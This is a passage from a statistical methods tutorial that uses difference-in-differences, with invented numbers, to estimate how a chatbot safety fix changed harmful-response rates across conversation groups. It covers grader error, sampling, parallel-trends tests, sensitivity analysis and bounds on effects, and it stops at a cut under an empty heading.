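When specificity drops, the grader flags more acceptable responses as harmful. Nearly all responses in both groups are acceptable, so both measured rates rise by about 49 and the contrast barely changes. But the pre-post changes are badly wrong. Group B seems to have become more harmful, although its true rate fell by 40.

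A change in sensitivity does not cancel, because the grader misses more harmful responses when there are more of them to miss. The −108 in the last row is closer to the truth than −95 only because two errors happen to offset each other. If the fix had done nothing, the same drop in sensitivity would have lowered A's measured rate by 40 and B's by 15, and the contrast of −25 would suggest that the fix worked better in crisis conversations.

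The developer can avoid most of this by keeping the sampled conversations from before the release and regrading them alongside the new ones, using the same frozen grader and rubric. Shuffling the two samples and hiding the dates also stops human graders' expectations of the new model from influencing their grades.

The grader must stay the same model throughout the comparison, which an unchanged name does not guarantee. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma version was stricter on a constructed test set, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five version updates it examined in essay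 scoring, and that the direction varied even within one family of models. Those graders ran on a hosted platform where the same model name can later refer to different software. A developer therefore needs a pinned version, and preferably its own copy of the model.

If the old responses are no longer available, a fixed set of human-labelled examples can at least show that the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) repeatedly scores such a set with the current grader. Because the examples and their labels never change, any systematic movement in the scores comes from the grader. In tests with a real version change, the method detected the drift in all 60 runs.

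Even a frozen grader can lose sensitivity on release day, because the new model writes differently. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety grader missed by up to 0.24. If the fix did nothing but the grader lost that much sensitivity, A's measured rate would fall by 96 and B's by 36. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording sways most of the AI graders it tested. A fix for crisis conversations may well make the model more apologetic. Li's fixed examples would not reveal this problem, since they contain none of the new model's responses.

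The developer therefore needs human labels for responses from both models. With sensitivity and specificity estimated from these labels, it can reverse the formula, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

**true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For group A before the fix, this gives (0.0368 − 0.005) / 0.795 = 0.04, or 400 per 10,000. Correcting one model's results with the grader's error rates on another model can be worse than not correcting them. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, and the first was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. In one AI grader's raw labels, it was 12.7 points behind, because the grader judged the two models' answers with very different accuracy. After both models' results were corrected with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind.

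Collecting enough of these labels is expensive when harm is uncommon. A random sample of 1,000 responses from group B after the fix would contain about 11 harmful ones, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The estimate of specificity has to be very precise, because an error of 0.005 shifts B's corrected rate by about 62 per 10,000, which is more than the fall in B's rate.

### Very rare harms

Suppose the developer also tracks a group C, too small to affect the shares of A and B, whose rate falls from 50 to 20. With 1,000 graded conversations a month, the developer would expect five harmful responses a month before the fix and two after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

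The contrast needs even larger samples because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With a perfect grader and 1,000 independent conversations per group and month, the contrast between A and B is −120 with a 95% interval of about ±183. With 10,000 conversations per group and month, the interval narrows to ±58. The contrast between B and C is only −10, and the developer would need about 130,000 conversations per group and month for that estimate to be twice its standard error.

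Finding no harmful responses in a sample doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a perfect grader finds none in 10,000 conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 per 10,000. A grader that misses many harmful responses provides much weaker evidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle transactions, examines a grader that caught about a fifth of known failure patterns. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a grader is uninformative about the true rate.

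False alarms also matter more as harm becomes rarer. In group C after the fix, the grader with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.995 would correctly flag 16 responses per 10,000 and wrongly flag 50. People can check the flagged responses, but they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many harmful responses the grader missed. A classifier that needs little compute can help by marking risky conversations. The developer can then sample these more heavily and weight the results to reflect their true share of all conversations.

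A model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, so a single response is weak evidence of how risky a particular question is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable response to each, but to 74% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation. Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate on single responses but reached only 64% after 10,000.

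Since 10,000 attempts per question is costly, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample responses from that, and weight each response by how likely the real model is to produce it:

**estimated risk = average of (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)**

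A harmful response that is 100 times more likely in the unsafe version counts as one hundredth of a response. The method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and can estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that risk, ordinary sampling would have about a 5% chance of finding any harmful responses among 500.

The result is the risk for one question. To turn it into a rate for a group, the developer must know how often users ask each question and in what words. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. The method also doesn't correct grader error. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 200 adds about 50 per 10,000 to the estimate, which is about 50 times a true risk of 1 per 10,000.

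### Points or percentages

So far, group parallel trends has meant equal changes in points, but some influences multiply rates instead of adding to them. Suppose a general upgrade to the model, released in the same week, would have prevented one harmful response in five whatever the topic. Both rates would have fallen by 20% without the fix:

| Invented example | Before | After, without the fix | Untreated trend | After, with the fix | Effect |
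|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 320 | −80 | 240 | −80 |
| Group B | 150 | 120 | −30 | 110 | −10 |

The true difference in effects is then −70, not −120, but that figure depends on the 20% fall. If both rates would have fallen by a fraction *f*, the difference is −120 + 250 × *f*, which is zero for a 48% fall and positive for a larger one. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) warns that when groups start at different levels, assuming equal changes in levels and assuming equal percentage changes can give answers that differ in both sign and size.

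Under equal percentage trends, we don't need to know *f* to identify the ratio of the fix's effect on A to its effect on B, where each effect is the factor by which the fix multiplied that group's rate. A's rate ended at 60% of its starting value and B's at 73%. Dividing 60% by 73% gives 0.82, so the factor for A was 18% lower than the factor for B.

The monthly history supports measuring the change in points rather than percentages. Both rates fell by exactly 30 each month before the release, but A's rate fell by 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.0%, while B's fell by 12.5%, 14.3% and 16.7%. This is evidence but not proof, as the tests of earlier trends in the next section show. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, point out that trends that are parallel on one scale before a treatment may not stay parallel on that scale afterwards.

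Equal absolute falls also cannot continue for long, because B would reach zero in five more months. A shared trend of −60 would take group C, which starts at 50, below zero. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) gives a similar example, in which adding one group's change to another's starting rate yields an impossible 130%.

Some analysts therefore assume equal changes in log-odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. This keeps every predicted rate between zero and one. If B's rate would have fallen from 150 to 120 without the fix, A's would have fallen to 322 assuming equal changes in log-odds, 320 assuming equal percentage changes, and 370 assuming equal point changes. The log-odds and percentage assumptions give similar results when the outcome is this uncommon.

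The choice of scale matters less when the groups start at similar rates. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that the gap between the points and log-odds predictions depends on how far apart the groups began and how much the comparison group's rate moved. If either is zero, the two predictions are the same. A developer with several possible comparison groups therefore has a reason to prefer one whose rate started close to group A's.

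Scale can matter even when each response is either harmful or acceptable. Roth and Sant'Anna show that recoding such an outcome, for example from 0 and 1 to 0 and 100, leaves parallel trends intact. That result doesn't cover the choice between points and percentages, which concerns the group's average rate, because taking the logarithm of an average is not the same as recoding each response.

Adding group C shows how much the scale can affect a ranking:

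| Group (invented) | Before | After | Change in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 240 | −160 | −40% |
| B | 150 | 110 | −40 | −27% |
| C | 50 | 20 | −30 | −60% |

If the groups would all have changed by the same number of points without the fix, its effect was most favourable in A and least favourable in C, whatever that number was. If they would all have changed by the same percentage, the percentage effect was most favourable in C and least favourable in B. A developer looking for the group where the fix works worst would therefore investigate C under the first assumption and B under the second.

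The scale for the trend assumption should depend on what was changing the rates. More false alarms from the grader raise every group's rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, whereas a general improvement in the model may remove the same share of each group's failures. The scale for reporting effects depends on what the reader has to decide. Percentage points, multiplied by the number of conversations, give the number of harmful responses avoided, while percentages show how much of a group's problem remains. The analyst should choose both scales before seeing the post-release results, and report how the answer changes under the other trend assumption.

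## Testing whether the groups would have moved in parallel

The contrast of −120 measures a difference between the fix's effects on the two groups only if group parallel trends holds. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns how the rates would have moved without the fix in a month when both groups had it. But the developer can check whether the rates moved together in earlier months, when neither group had the fix. Economists call this a *pre-trend test*.

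The running example passes this test perfectly because both rates fell by 30 every month. In real samples of 20,000 graded conversations per group per month, the two monthly changes would typically differ by about 20 by chance, even if the underlying trends were identical.

Parallel rates before the release are evidence about the release month only if whatever kept them parallel still applied that month. Shahn and Hatfield treat this as a separate assumption, which extends parallel trends to earlier periods so that researchers have something to check. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that even trends that were exactly parallel in earlier periods may not stay parallel.

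A longer history is more reassuring because, as a post on the World Bank blog Development Impact argues, more periods give a difference in trends more time to emerge. But old data can be irrelevant. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) observes that researchers studying Covid cases would learn very little from parallel trends before 2019. Similarly, data from months when the chatbot ran on a model the developer has since retired may reveal little about the current one.

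### What passing the test is worth

Researchers commonly test whether the difference in the groups' trends before the fix is statistically significant, and treat the groups as parallel if it is not. A small or noisy sample makes this test easier to pass.

In a variant of the example, B's four earlier rates were 195, 180, 165 and 150, and everything else is the same. B's rate was falling by 15 a month and A's by 30, so the gap was narrowing by 15 a month. If that had continued, the earlier trends would account for −15 of the contrast, and the true difference in effects would be −105. With 20,000 independent conversations per group and month, the estimated difference between the slopes has a standard error of about 7.7. A test at the usual 5% level would therefore miss a true difference of 15 about half the time.

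Roth looked for this problem in three leading economics journals. Of 70 papers published or accepted between 2014 and mid-2018 that plotted earlier trends, 12 had data and methods he could use. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out. Roth then simulated each study with a straight-line difference in trends that its test would catch 80% of the time. The resulting bias was often about as large as the reported effect, and in several cases the 95% confidence interval missed the true effect more than half the time. The simulations cover only straight-line differences. Papers whose earlier trends look parallel may also be easier to publish, which would make this sample look worse than economics research in general.

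Selecting studies that pass can make the remaining bias worse. Roth shows that, among those studies:

**average estimate = true effect + bias from unequal trends + extra bias from selection**

The extra term arises because the test and the estimate share data. In the variant, the gap was already narrowing before the release. The test is more likely to miss this if, by chance, the sample from the last month before the release shows too large a gap. That month is also the starting point for the contrast, so the same error exaggerates the fall in the gap after the release. Among samples that pass, the bias is about −23 on average instead of −15. If trends are parallel, an ordinary two-sided test adds no such bias. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations in which passing the test gives much less protection against false findings than researchers might expect, especially when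 the difference in trends is small.

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, still recommend testing in most cases, because it also screens out some bad comparisons. Whether it reduces the average bias depends on how common bad comparisons are. If one in ten of the comparisons a developer might run had the variant's difference in trends and the rest had none, testing would cut the average bias from 1.5 to about 1.3, by their formula. If half of them had it, testing would raise the average bias from 7.5 to about 8. But in their simulation modelled on US divorce laws, also with half of the studies flawed, testing reduced the bias of standard regression estimates.

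They also warn against testing many earlier periods one at a time. In the same simulation, testing 14 earlier periods this way wrongly rejected parallel trends in 43% of the sound studies, instead of the intended 5%. Adjusting for the number of tests reduced this to about 15%.

### Testing that the difference is small

An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the groups' trends differ by at least some amount that matters. The groups pass only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, so passing is harder with a small sample and easier with a very large one. In an ordinary test, a very large sample would make the groups fail over even a trivial difference.

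In *Nothing to See Here?* (2018, since revised), Bilinski and Hatfield reviewed 51 difference-in-differences studies from two leading medical journals. In 27 of the studies, researchers judged the earlier trends by eye. In 18, they tested for a difference in slopes and took a non-significant result to mean that the trends were parallel.

Bilinski and Hatfield propose measuring how much a difference in trends would change the estimated effect. The analyst estimates the effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing the groups different slopes, and tests whether the two estimates differ by less than a threshold.

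In the variant, A's rate falls by 205 from its four-month average of 445, and B's falls by 62.5 from its average of 172.5. The first estimate is therefore −142.5. The second, which removes the steady narrowing of the gap, is −105, a difference of 37.5. Suppose the developer decided beforehand to tolerate a difference of up to 60. Allowing for sampling error, the data cannot rule out a difference as large as 69, so the variant fails. It would have narrowly passed the ordinary test, with a p-value of 0.052. With the original history, both estimates are −120 and the data rule out a difference of more than about 32, so the groups pass.

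*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) describes tests of the earlier gaps themselves, each compared with the gap in the last month before the treatment. In the variant, the differences are 45, 30 and 15. The analyst can set a limit on the largest difference (45), the average (30), or the root mean square (about 32), the square root of the average squared difference. The plain average can mislead when positive and negative differences cancel out.

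The threshold is hard to choose. Drug regulators often prescribe one for equivalence trials, but no such convention exists for chatbots. Dette and Schumann suggest that researchers who can't justify a threshold report the smallest one at which the groups would pass. If that threshold is larger than the estimated effect, a difference in trends could account for the whole result.

Passing an equivalence test is evidence only about the period before the fix. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) connects that evidence to the later period by assuming that if the earlier departures from parallel trends are below a limit set in advance, the later ones are no worse than the earlier ones. If the earlier departures exceed the limit, the later ones could be any size and the analyst should report no estimate. Mikhaeil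 and Harshaw's confidence intervals allow for the earlier departures and remain valid after a study has passed the test. They applied the method to a Vietnamese reform that abolished some district councils. For two outcomes the groups passed, and the intervals included zero. For a third, whether a district had an agricultural advice centre, the earlier trends differed too much and they gave no estimate.

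### How large a departure would overturn the result

Instead of deciding whether trends were parallel, a developer can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a widely used way to do this. Applied to the variant, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the contrast, which is −120.
2. For each earlier month, subtract B's change from A's. The result is −15 every time, so the largest departure from parallel is 15.
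3. Choose a multiple, M, and assume that the departure in the release month was at most M times as large, in either direction.
4. Subtract every departure this allows from the contrast. With M = 1, the departure is between −15 and +15, so the difference in effects is between −135 and −105.
5. Increase M until the range reaches zero. The value at which this happens is the *breakdown value*.

| M | Largest departure allowed | Difference between the fix's effects |
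|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −120 |
| 1 | 15 | −135 to −105 |
| 2 | 30 | −150 to −90 |
| 4 | 60 | −180 to −60 |
| 8 | 120 | −240 to 0 |

Sampling error aside, the fix's effect was more favourable in A than in B unless the departure in the release month was at least eight times the largest earlier one. Rambachan and Roth's software accounts for sampling error in both the contrast and the earlier departures, which lowers the breakdown value. Published values can be far below eight. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, reports 0.30 for comments per day and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. A departure half as large as the largest earlier one would be enough to make the result for comments per day statistically insignificant.

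The result also depends on how the analyst summarises the earlier departures from parallel trends. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method so that the limit can depend on the average earlier departure instead of the largest. If the gap had narrowed by 15 in one of the three earlier intervals and stayed constant in the other two, the average would be 5. Allowing a departure of that size gives a range of −125 to −115. In the original example the earlier departures are all zero, so any multiple of them is also zero and the estimate stays at −120. Reporting only that number would overstate the precision, because the data are too noisy to establish that the true departures were zero.

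Limits of this kind suit sudden, one-off shocks, such as the product changes a developer makes most months. For gradual drift, such as a slow change in the user base, Rambachan and Roth instead limit how much the difference between the slopes can change from one period to the next. In the variant, continuing the narrowing of 15 a month gives an estimate of −105. If the monthly narrowing could have sped up or slowed down by 10, the range is −115 to −95.

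Neither kind of limit is reliable if the release month was unusual. When a developer releases many changes at once, the groups might have diverged more that month than in quieter months, even without the fix.

### When something else happens in the release month

A disturbance that begins at the same time as the fix would not appear in earlier trends. For each invented case below, the measured contrast is −120, and we give what the true difference between the fix's effects on the groups would be.

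| What happened | True difference | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage brings people in more severe crises to the chatbot, raising A's rate by 40 | −160 | Crisis conversations surge on the day of the news, and opening messages become more severe |
| A second safeguard, which covers only crisis conversations, lowers A's rate by 50 | −70 | Release notes, or a sudden drop in the daily rate on a different date from the fix |
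| A rival service attracts people in severe crises, lowering A's rate by 30 | −90 | Long-standing users start fewer crisis conversations after the rival launches |
| A quarter of group A got the fix a month early, lowering its starting rate by 40 | −160 | Records of who had which version, and a dip in A's rate before the official release |

If the same things happened in group B, the errors would have the opposite sign. For example, if news of a drug shortage prompted riskier medical questions in B, B's rate would rise and the fix would look more effective in A than it was.

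If a second product change ships on the same day as the fix, its effect on the rates can't be separated from the fix's. The developer may still know whether the second change raised or lowered the rates. Rambachan and Roth show how to use such knowledge to limit the possible bias to one direction. If the second safeguard lowered A's rate by 0 to 50, and the trends were otherwise parallel, the difference in the fix's effects lies between −120 and −70.

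Users also respond to the fix itself. Some may find wordings that get around it, and A's rate will then climb back over the following months. The first month's contrast would then measure a real but temporary effect. Repeating the calculation every month would show this, though the parallel-trends assumption becomes harder to defend as time passes. If the fix makes the chatbot refuse more often, some people may take their questions to another service. The chatbot's harmful-output rate would fall, but some of the harm may have moved to that service.

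Early exposure violates the no-anticipation assumption, not parallel trends. The simplest remedy is to move the baseline back to a month before anyone had the fix.

If the records are incomplete, the developer can vary both assumptions together, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) proposes. If early exposure lowered B's starting rate by some amount, B's later fall would look too small and the contrast would be too negative by that amount. The fix's effect was more favourable in A as long as that amount and the departure from parallel trends add up to less than 120. If early exposure accounts for 60, a departure of 60 is enough to overturn the result. That is four times the largest earlier departure in the variant, compared with eight times if early exposure had no effect.

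### Fixes that follow a bad month

Developers often release a fix because the harmful-output rate has just jumped. A jump is partly chance or a passing event, so the next month's rate will probably be lower even without the fix. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a one-off spike accounted for 60 of A's 400 in the last month. Even without the fix, A's rate would have fallen by 60 more than B's when the spike ended. The fix therefore accounts for only half of the contrast of −120, and the true difference in effects is −60.

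A spike should be visible in the history. If A's four earlier rates had been 430, 400, 370 and 400, the gap between the groups would have been 190 for three months and then 250. In the running example, A's 400 continues the straight line of the earlier months, so a spike of 60 would have to have been offset by an equally large real improvement, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

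Job-training programmes show the same pattern. Participants' earnings tend to fall before they enrol and recover afterwards, so training can get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Economists call the fall *Ashenfelter's dip*.

The problem depends on how long shocks last. *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (Shahn, 2022) includes the case of a *random walk*, in which each change in the outcome is permanent and the next is equally likely to go up or down. Past outcomes can then trigger the treatment without breaking parallel trends, because nothing pulls the outcome back to its earlier level. A's rate would probably drop back after a jump caused by a week of news coverage, but the developer should not expect it to if the jump came from a new group of users who stayed.

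Averaging over several earlier months reduces the error. If the baseline is the average of all four months, a spike of 60 in the last one changes the contrast by only 15. The developer could also leave out the month that prompted the fix, but it would then have to assume parallel trends over a longer period.

### Sampling error and shocks to a whole group

With *p* for a sample's harmful-output rate as a fraction and *n* for its number of independent conversations, the standard error of the contrast is:

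**√[sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four samples]**

With 20,000 conversations per group and month, this gives about 21 per 10,000, and a 95% interval from −161 to −79.

Conversations are not independent if many come from the same users. Someone in a long crisis may have thirty similar conversations, which give the developer less information than thirty conversations with different people would. *Clustering* the standard errors by user accounts for this. If clustering doubles the variance, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, to about 30, and the interval becomes −178 to −62.

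Neither figure includes shocks that affect a whole group. A news story about suicide can change crisis conversations across all users in the same month. Grading more of that month's conversations would measure the changed rate more precisely, but would not show what the rate would have been in an ordinary month. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, use a formula that separates the two sources of error:

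**variance of a group's change = part from shared shocks + part from individuals / group size**

Only the sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that shared shocks typically move each group's rate by 20 in any month, independently of other months and of the other group. The contrast uses four group-months, so even with unlimited conversations these shocks would give it a standard error of √(4 × 20²) = 40. Combined with the sampling error of 21, this gives a total standard error of about 45 and an interval from −208 to −32.

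With only two groups and one release, the developer cannot estimate the shared part from the release month, because a shock to A looks exactly like a larger effect in A. Abadie and colleagues make the same point about comparing two US states, each with its own random ups and downs. They hope that comparisons across many states will average these out. Ignoring shared shocks can produce far too many false positives. Alvarez and Ferman give examples with few treated groups in which a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so more than 60% of the time.

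### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

A *placebo date* is a date on which nothing relevant to the comparison happened. The developer pretends the fix came out then and calculates the contrast as usual. In the running example, the three possible placebo dates before the release each give −30 − (−30) = 0.

With a longer history, placebo dates also show how large the shared shocks usually are. If the developer has 24 earlier months, it can calculate 23 placebo contrasts. If the release date were no different from the others, the real contrast would have a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of being the most negative. With only three placebo dates, that chance is 1 in 4, so −120 is not strong evidence by this measure, even though all three placebos are zero. The developer should include months with other product changes or news events, because those are the shocks it wants to measure, but leave out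 months in which some users already had the fix.

Researchers also use placebo dates to decide how large a departure from parallel trends to allow in a sensitivity analysis. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) cautions that errors in predicting earlier outcomes are a better guide to what would have happened without a policy than to what would happen under one. The months before the fix are therefore a better check on whether the groups would have moved in parallel without it than on whether they would have moved equally with it.

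A *placebo outcome* is one that the fix cannot change but other disturbances might. For a fix to crisis and medical answers, the developer could grade the same responses for an unrelated fault, such as wrong dates. If that fault became much rarer in group A than in group B after the release, another product change probably affected group A. The developer could also use the severity of users' first messages to detect shifts in who is writing, at least until people learn how the new model behaves.

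Roth describes a method by Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro that corrects the estimate using a measure that responds to the same disturbance as the outcome but not to the treatment. A placebo outcome that stays flat rules out only the disturbances that would have moved it. If the placebo outcome is wrong dates, for instance, it would stay flat even if a second safeguard changed only advice about self-harm.

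## Getting from a difference between effects to the effect itself

Under group parallel trends, the fix's effect in group A equals its effect in group B minus 120, so anything the developer learns about the effect in B also applies to the effect in A, shifted by 120. Learning the average effect across all conversations would be just as useful, because any one of these three effects determines the other two. The strongest assumption a developer can make is that the fix did nothing in group B.

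### A group the fix cannot change

If the fix had no effect in B, its effect in A is −120. B's fall of 40 is then the untreated trend, which A shares, so without the fix A's rate would have been 360 instead of 240.

Xu and colleagues call this assumption an *exclusion restriction*. In the notation used earlier:

**E[Y₁(1) | B] = E[Y₁(0) | B]**

Under this restriction, B's average outcome after the release is the same with the fix as without it. Because the restriction concerns only the average, it would hold even if the fix prevented ten harmful responses in B and caused ten others. Xu and colleagues show that if group parallel trends, consistency and no anticipation also hold, the comparison becomes ordinary difference-in-differences with B as the control group.

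Xu and colleagues take their example of a plausible exclusion restriction from the Chinese bond market. On 8 December 2014, policymakers stopped investors from using bonds rated below AAA as collateral. The rule applied to the whole market, but AAA bonds kept their eligibility and AA− bonds had never had it. Only AA and AA+ bonds lost eligibility, so the others can serve as controls. The rule may still have affected AAA bonds, because investors who still needed collateral may have bought more of them and pushed up their prices. They call the restriction implausible in the study of the Chinese famine, where it would mean that the famine had no effect on deaths in one of the two groups of counties.

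Whether the developer can assume that the fix barely affects a group of prompts depends on how the fix works. Suppose the fix is a classifier that reads each message and passes conversations about suicide to a more careful model, while the ordinary model stays the same. If B consists of medical questions and the logs show that the classifier almost never flags them, the developer has good reason to put the fix's effect on B near zero.

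If the developer instead retrains the model on crisis conversations, the case is much weaker, because the same model answers every topic. It may become generally more cautious and start refusing questions about painkillers. It may also adopt a warmer tone on every topic and then agree too readily with people who misjudge their symptoms. A new line in the system prompt carries similar risks.

Any error in the effect assumed for group B produces an equal error in the estimated effect for group A. If refusals spread to B and prevented 15 harmful answers per 10,000, the effect in A is −135, and treating B as unaffected understates the fix's effect. If the warmer tone caused 15 harmful answers per 10,000 in B, the effect in A is only −105.

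The fix can also affect group B by changing what users ask. Shahn and Hatfield state the usual assumption of *no interference*, that treating one unit does not change another's outcome. But if the new model refers someone to a helpline, that person may not then ask the chatbot about doses of medication. Group B would then contain fewer risky questions, even though the fix did not change any medical answers.

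A group that the fix clearly cannot affect may also be too different from A to share its trend. Recipe questions might produce only two harmful responses per 10,000, so their rate could not fall by 30 per 10,000. A more useful group would be conversations about low mood that the classifier scores just below its threshold. They resemble crisis conversations, and news events or changes in the user base would probably affect both similarly. The developer should apply the same classifier and threshold to conversations from before the release.

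### Triple differences

Economists often meet the zero-effect assumption in *triple differences*. This design compares two subgroups' changes where a policy applies, and subtracts the same comparison from a place where it does not. Suppose the developer had shipped the fix only in its app, with the usual changes of −160 and −40, while on the website the rate fell by 50 in crisis conversations and by 20 in medical ones (also invented):

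**[−160 − (−40)] − [−50 − (−20)] = −120 + 30 = −90**

On the website, which did not have the fix, A's rate fell by 30 more than B's, and the third difference subtracts this. The developer no longer has to assume group parallel trends, only that without the fix, the gap between the two groups would have changed by the same amount in the app as on the website.

The result of −90 is still a difference between two effects. Caron (2026), in *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, explains that this difference equals the effect in the subgroup of interest only if the policy leaves the comparison subgroup unaffected. The condition matters for many studies, since more than one in twenty papers in top economics journals used triple differences in 2025.

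Caron's main example is a 1994 study by Gruber of laws that required health insurance to cover childbirth. The laws raised the cost of employing people likely to use the coverage, such as women of childbearing age. Gruber asked whether their wages fell as a result, using single men and older workers for comparison. But employers could respond by hiring more people from the comparison subgroup, which would change its wages too. Where that is a concern, Caron recommends interpreting the result as a difference between effects.

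After a universal rollout, the developer lacks the second bracket of the formula, so it needs both group parallel trends and a zero effect in B.

### Limits on the effect in one group

A developer that cannot justify assuming the fix had no effect in B may still be able to justify a range for that effect. Subtracting 120 from both ends of the range gives the range for A. If B's effect lies between −20 and 0, A's lies between −140 and −120.

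| What the developer assumes besides group parallel trends (invented) | Effect in B | Effect in A |
|---|---|---|
| Only that no rate can go below zero | +110 or lower | −10 or lower |
| The fix did not make B worse | 0 or lower | −120 or lower |
| The fix altered at most 20 responses per 10,000 in B | −20 to +20 | −140 to −100 |
| Both of the previous two | −20 to 0 | −140 to −120 |
| The fix did not make B worse, and the rates would not have risen without it | −40 to 0 | −160 to −120 |

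The second row gives a one-sided bound. If the fix did not increase harm in medical conversations, it lowered the rate in crisis conversations by at least 120. The developer does not need to know how much the fix helped in medical conversations, because any benefit there means the reduction in crisis conversations was larger than 120.

Whether that assumption holds depends on what the graders count as harm, even when developers designed the change to reduce harm. If the rubric treats a refusal to give urgent medical advice as harmful, a fix that causes more refusals could make B worse. Before relying on the bound, the developer should read a sample of the new medical answers and look for harms that the old model rarely caused.

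The limit of 20 responses could come from the logs of a safeguard that acts on individual responses. If the safeguard altered 20 of every 10,000 medical responses, it cannot have prevented or caused more than 20 harmful ones among those 10,000. This reasoning doesn't work for a retrained model, which may word every response differently. The developer would then need to test both versions on the same medical questions.

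The last row also limits the untreated trend by assuming that B's rate would not have risen without the fix. The rate fell by 40, so under this assumption the fix lowered it by at most 40. A news event that brought riskier questions in the release month would break the assumption.

All these ranges treat the contrast of −120 as exact. With 20,000 graded conversations per group per month, its 95% interval runs from −161 to −79. If the effect in B is between −20 and 0, that interval gives a range of −181 to −79 for the effect in A. If the groups' untreated trends might also have differed by up to 15, the range widens to between −196 and −64, which still means the fix reduced harm in group A.

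### Borrowing an average effect

Sometimes the developer can estimate the fix's average effect over all conversations but not its effect in each group. Bonander shows how to combine such an average with the groups' changes. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Under group parallel trends, each group's change is the shared untreated trend plus the group's effect.
2. Average this over the groups, weighted by their shares of conversations. Average change = shared untreated trend + average effect.
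3. Subtract the second equation from the first. The shared trend cancels, which leaves group change − average change = group effect − average effect.

Rearranging gives:

**group effect = average effect + group change − average change**

In the running example, the average change is −70. Suppose the developer learns that the average effect was −40, perhaps by keeping a few users on the old version or by running recorded conversations through both versions. Then:

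- **A's effect** = −40 + (−160) − (−70) = −130
- **B's effect** = −40 + (−40) − (−70) = −10

These two effects average −40 when weighted by the groups' shares, as they should. The implied untreated trend is −30, the same as in each of the earlier months.

An error in the estimated average effect shifts both groups' estimated effects by the same amount. This error was the larger source of uncertainty in one of Bonander's simulations. Using 30 periods of history instead of 10 to estimate the average effect reduced the typical error from 0.275 to 0.237. Surveying 2,500 people per wave instead of 500 to estimate the group changes reduced it only to 0.271. A developer in a similar position would gain more from a better estimate of the average than from grading more conversations in each group.

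The average effect also has to cover the same conversations and the same month as the group changes. The developer couldn't use an average that leaves out people in crisis, or one over the first three months if users learned to get around the fix in the second month. But it could measure the effect in medical conversations alone, without keeping anyone in crisis on the old version. A result of −10 there would be enough to put A's effect at −130.

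#### The Massachusetts health reform

Bonander applies the formula to the health reform that Massachusetts passed in 2006 and largely put into effect during 2007. A detailed survey of adults aged 18 to 64 in the state covered their insurance and education, with nearly 3,000 usable responses in each of the two years. Nobody ran the same survey in other states, so the survey alone could show only how the reform's effects differed between groups. Bonander estimated the average effect by comparing coverage in Massachusetts with coverage in 47 other states, using a separate national survey. By the last quarter of 2007, the reform had raised coverage by an estimated 4.64 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 8.44.

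Bonander then compared three education groups, giving each the same mix of ages and sexes. Coverage in the least educated group rose by 10.15 points, compared with an average of 6.95. The formula gives 4.64 + 10.15 − 6.95, or about 7.85 points.

| Education | Effect relative to the average | Effect from the formula | Effect from individual data in all the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +3.20 | 7.85 | 6.56 |
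| Some college | −0.77 | 3.87 | 2.51 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | −2.45 | 2.20 | 2.73 |

The last column is a check that a developer could rarely make. The national survey also recorded education, so Bonander could compare each group directly with similar people elsewhere. Both methods give by far the largest effect for the least educated, but they differ on which of the other two groups gained more. The check is not fully independent, because both columns use the national survey to estimate how much coverage would have changed without the reform.

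#### Groups with different mixes

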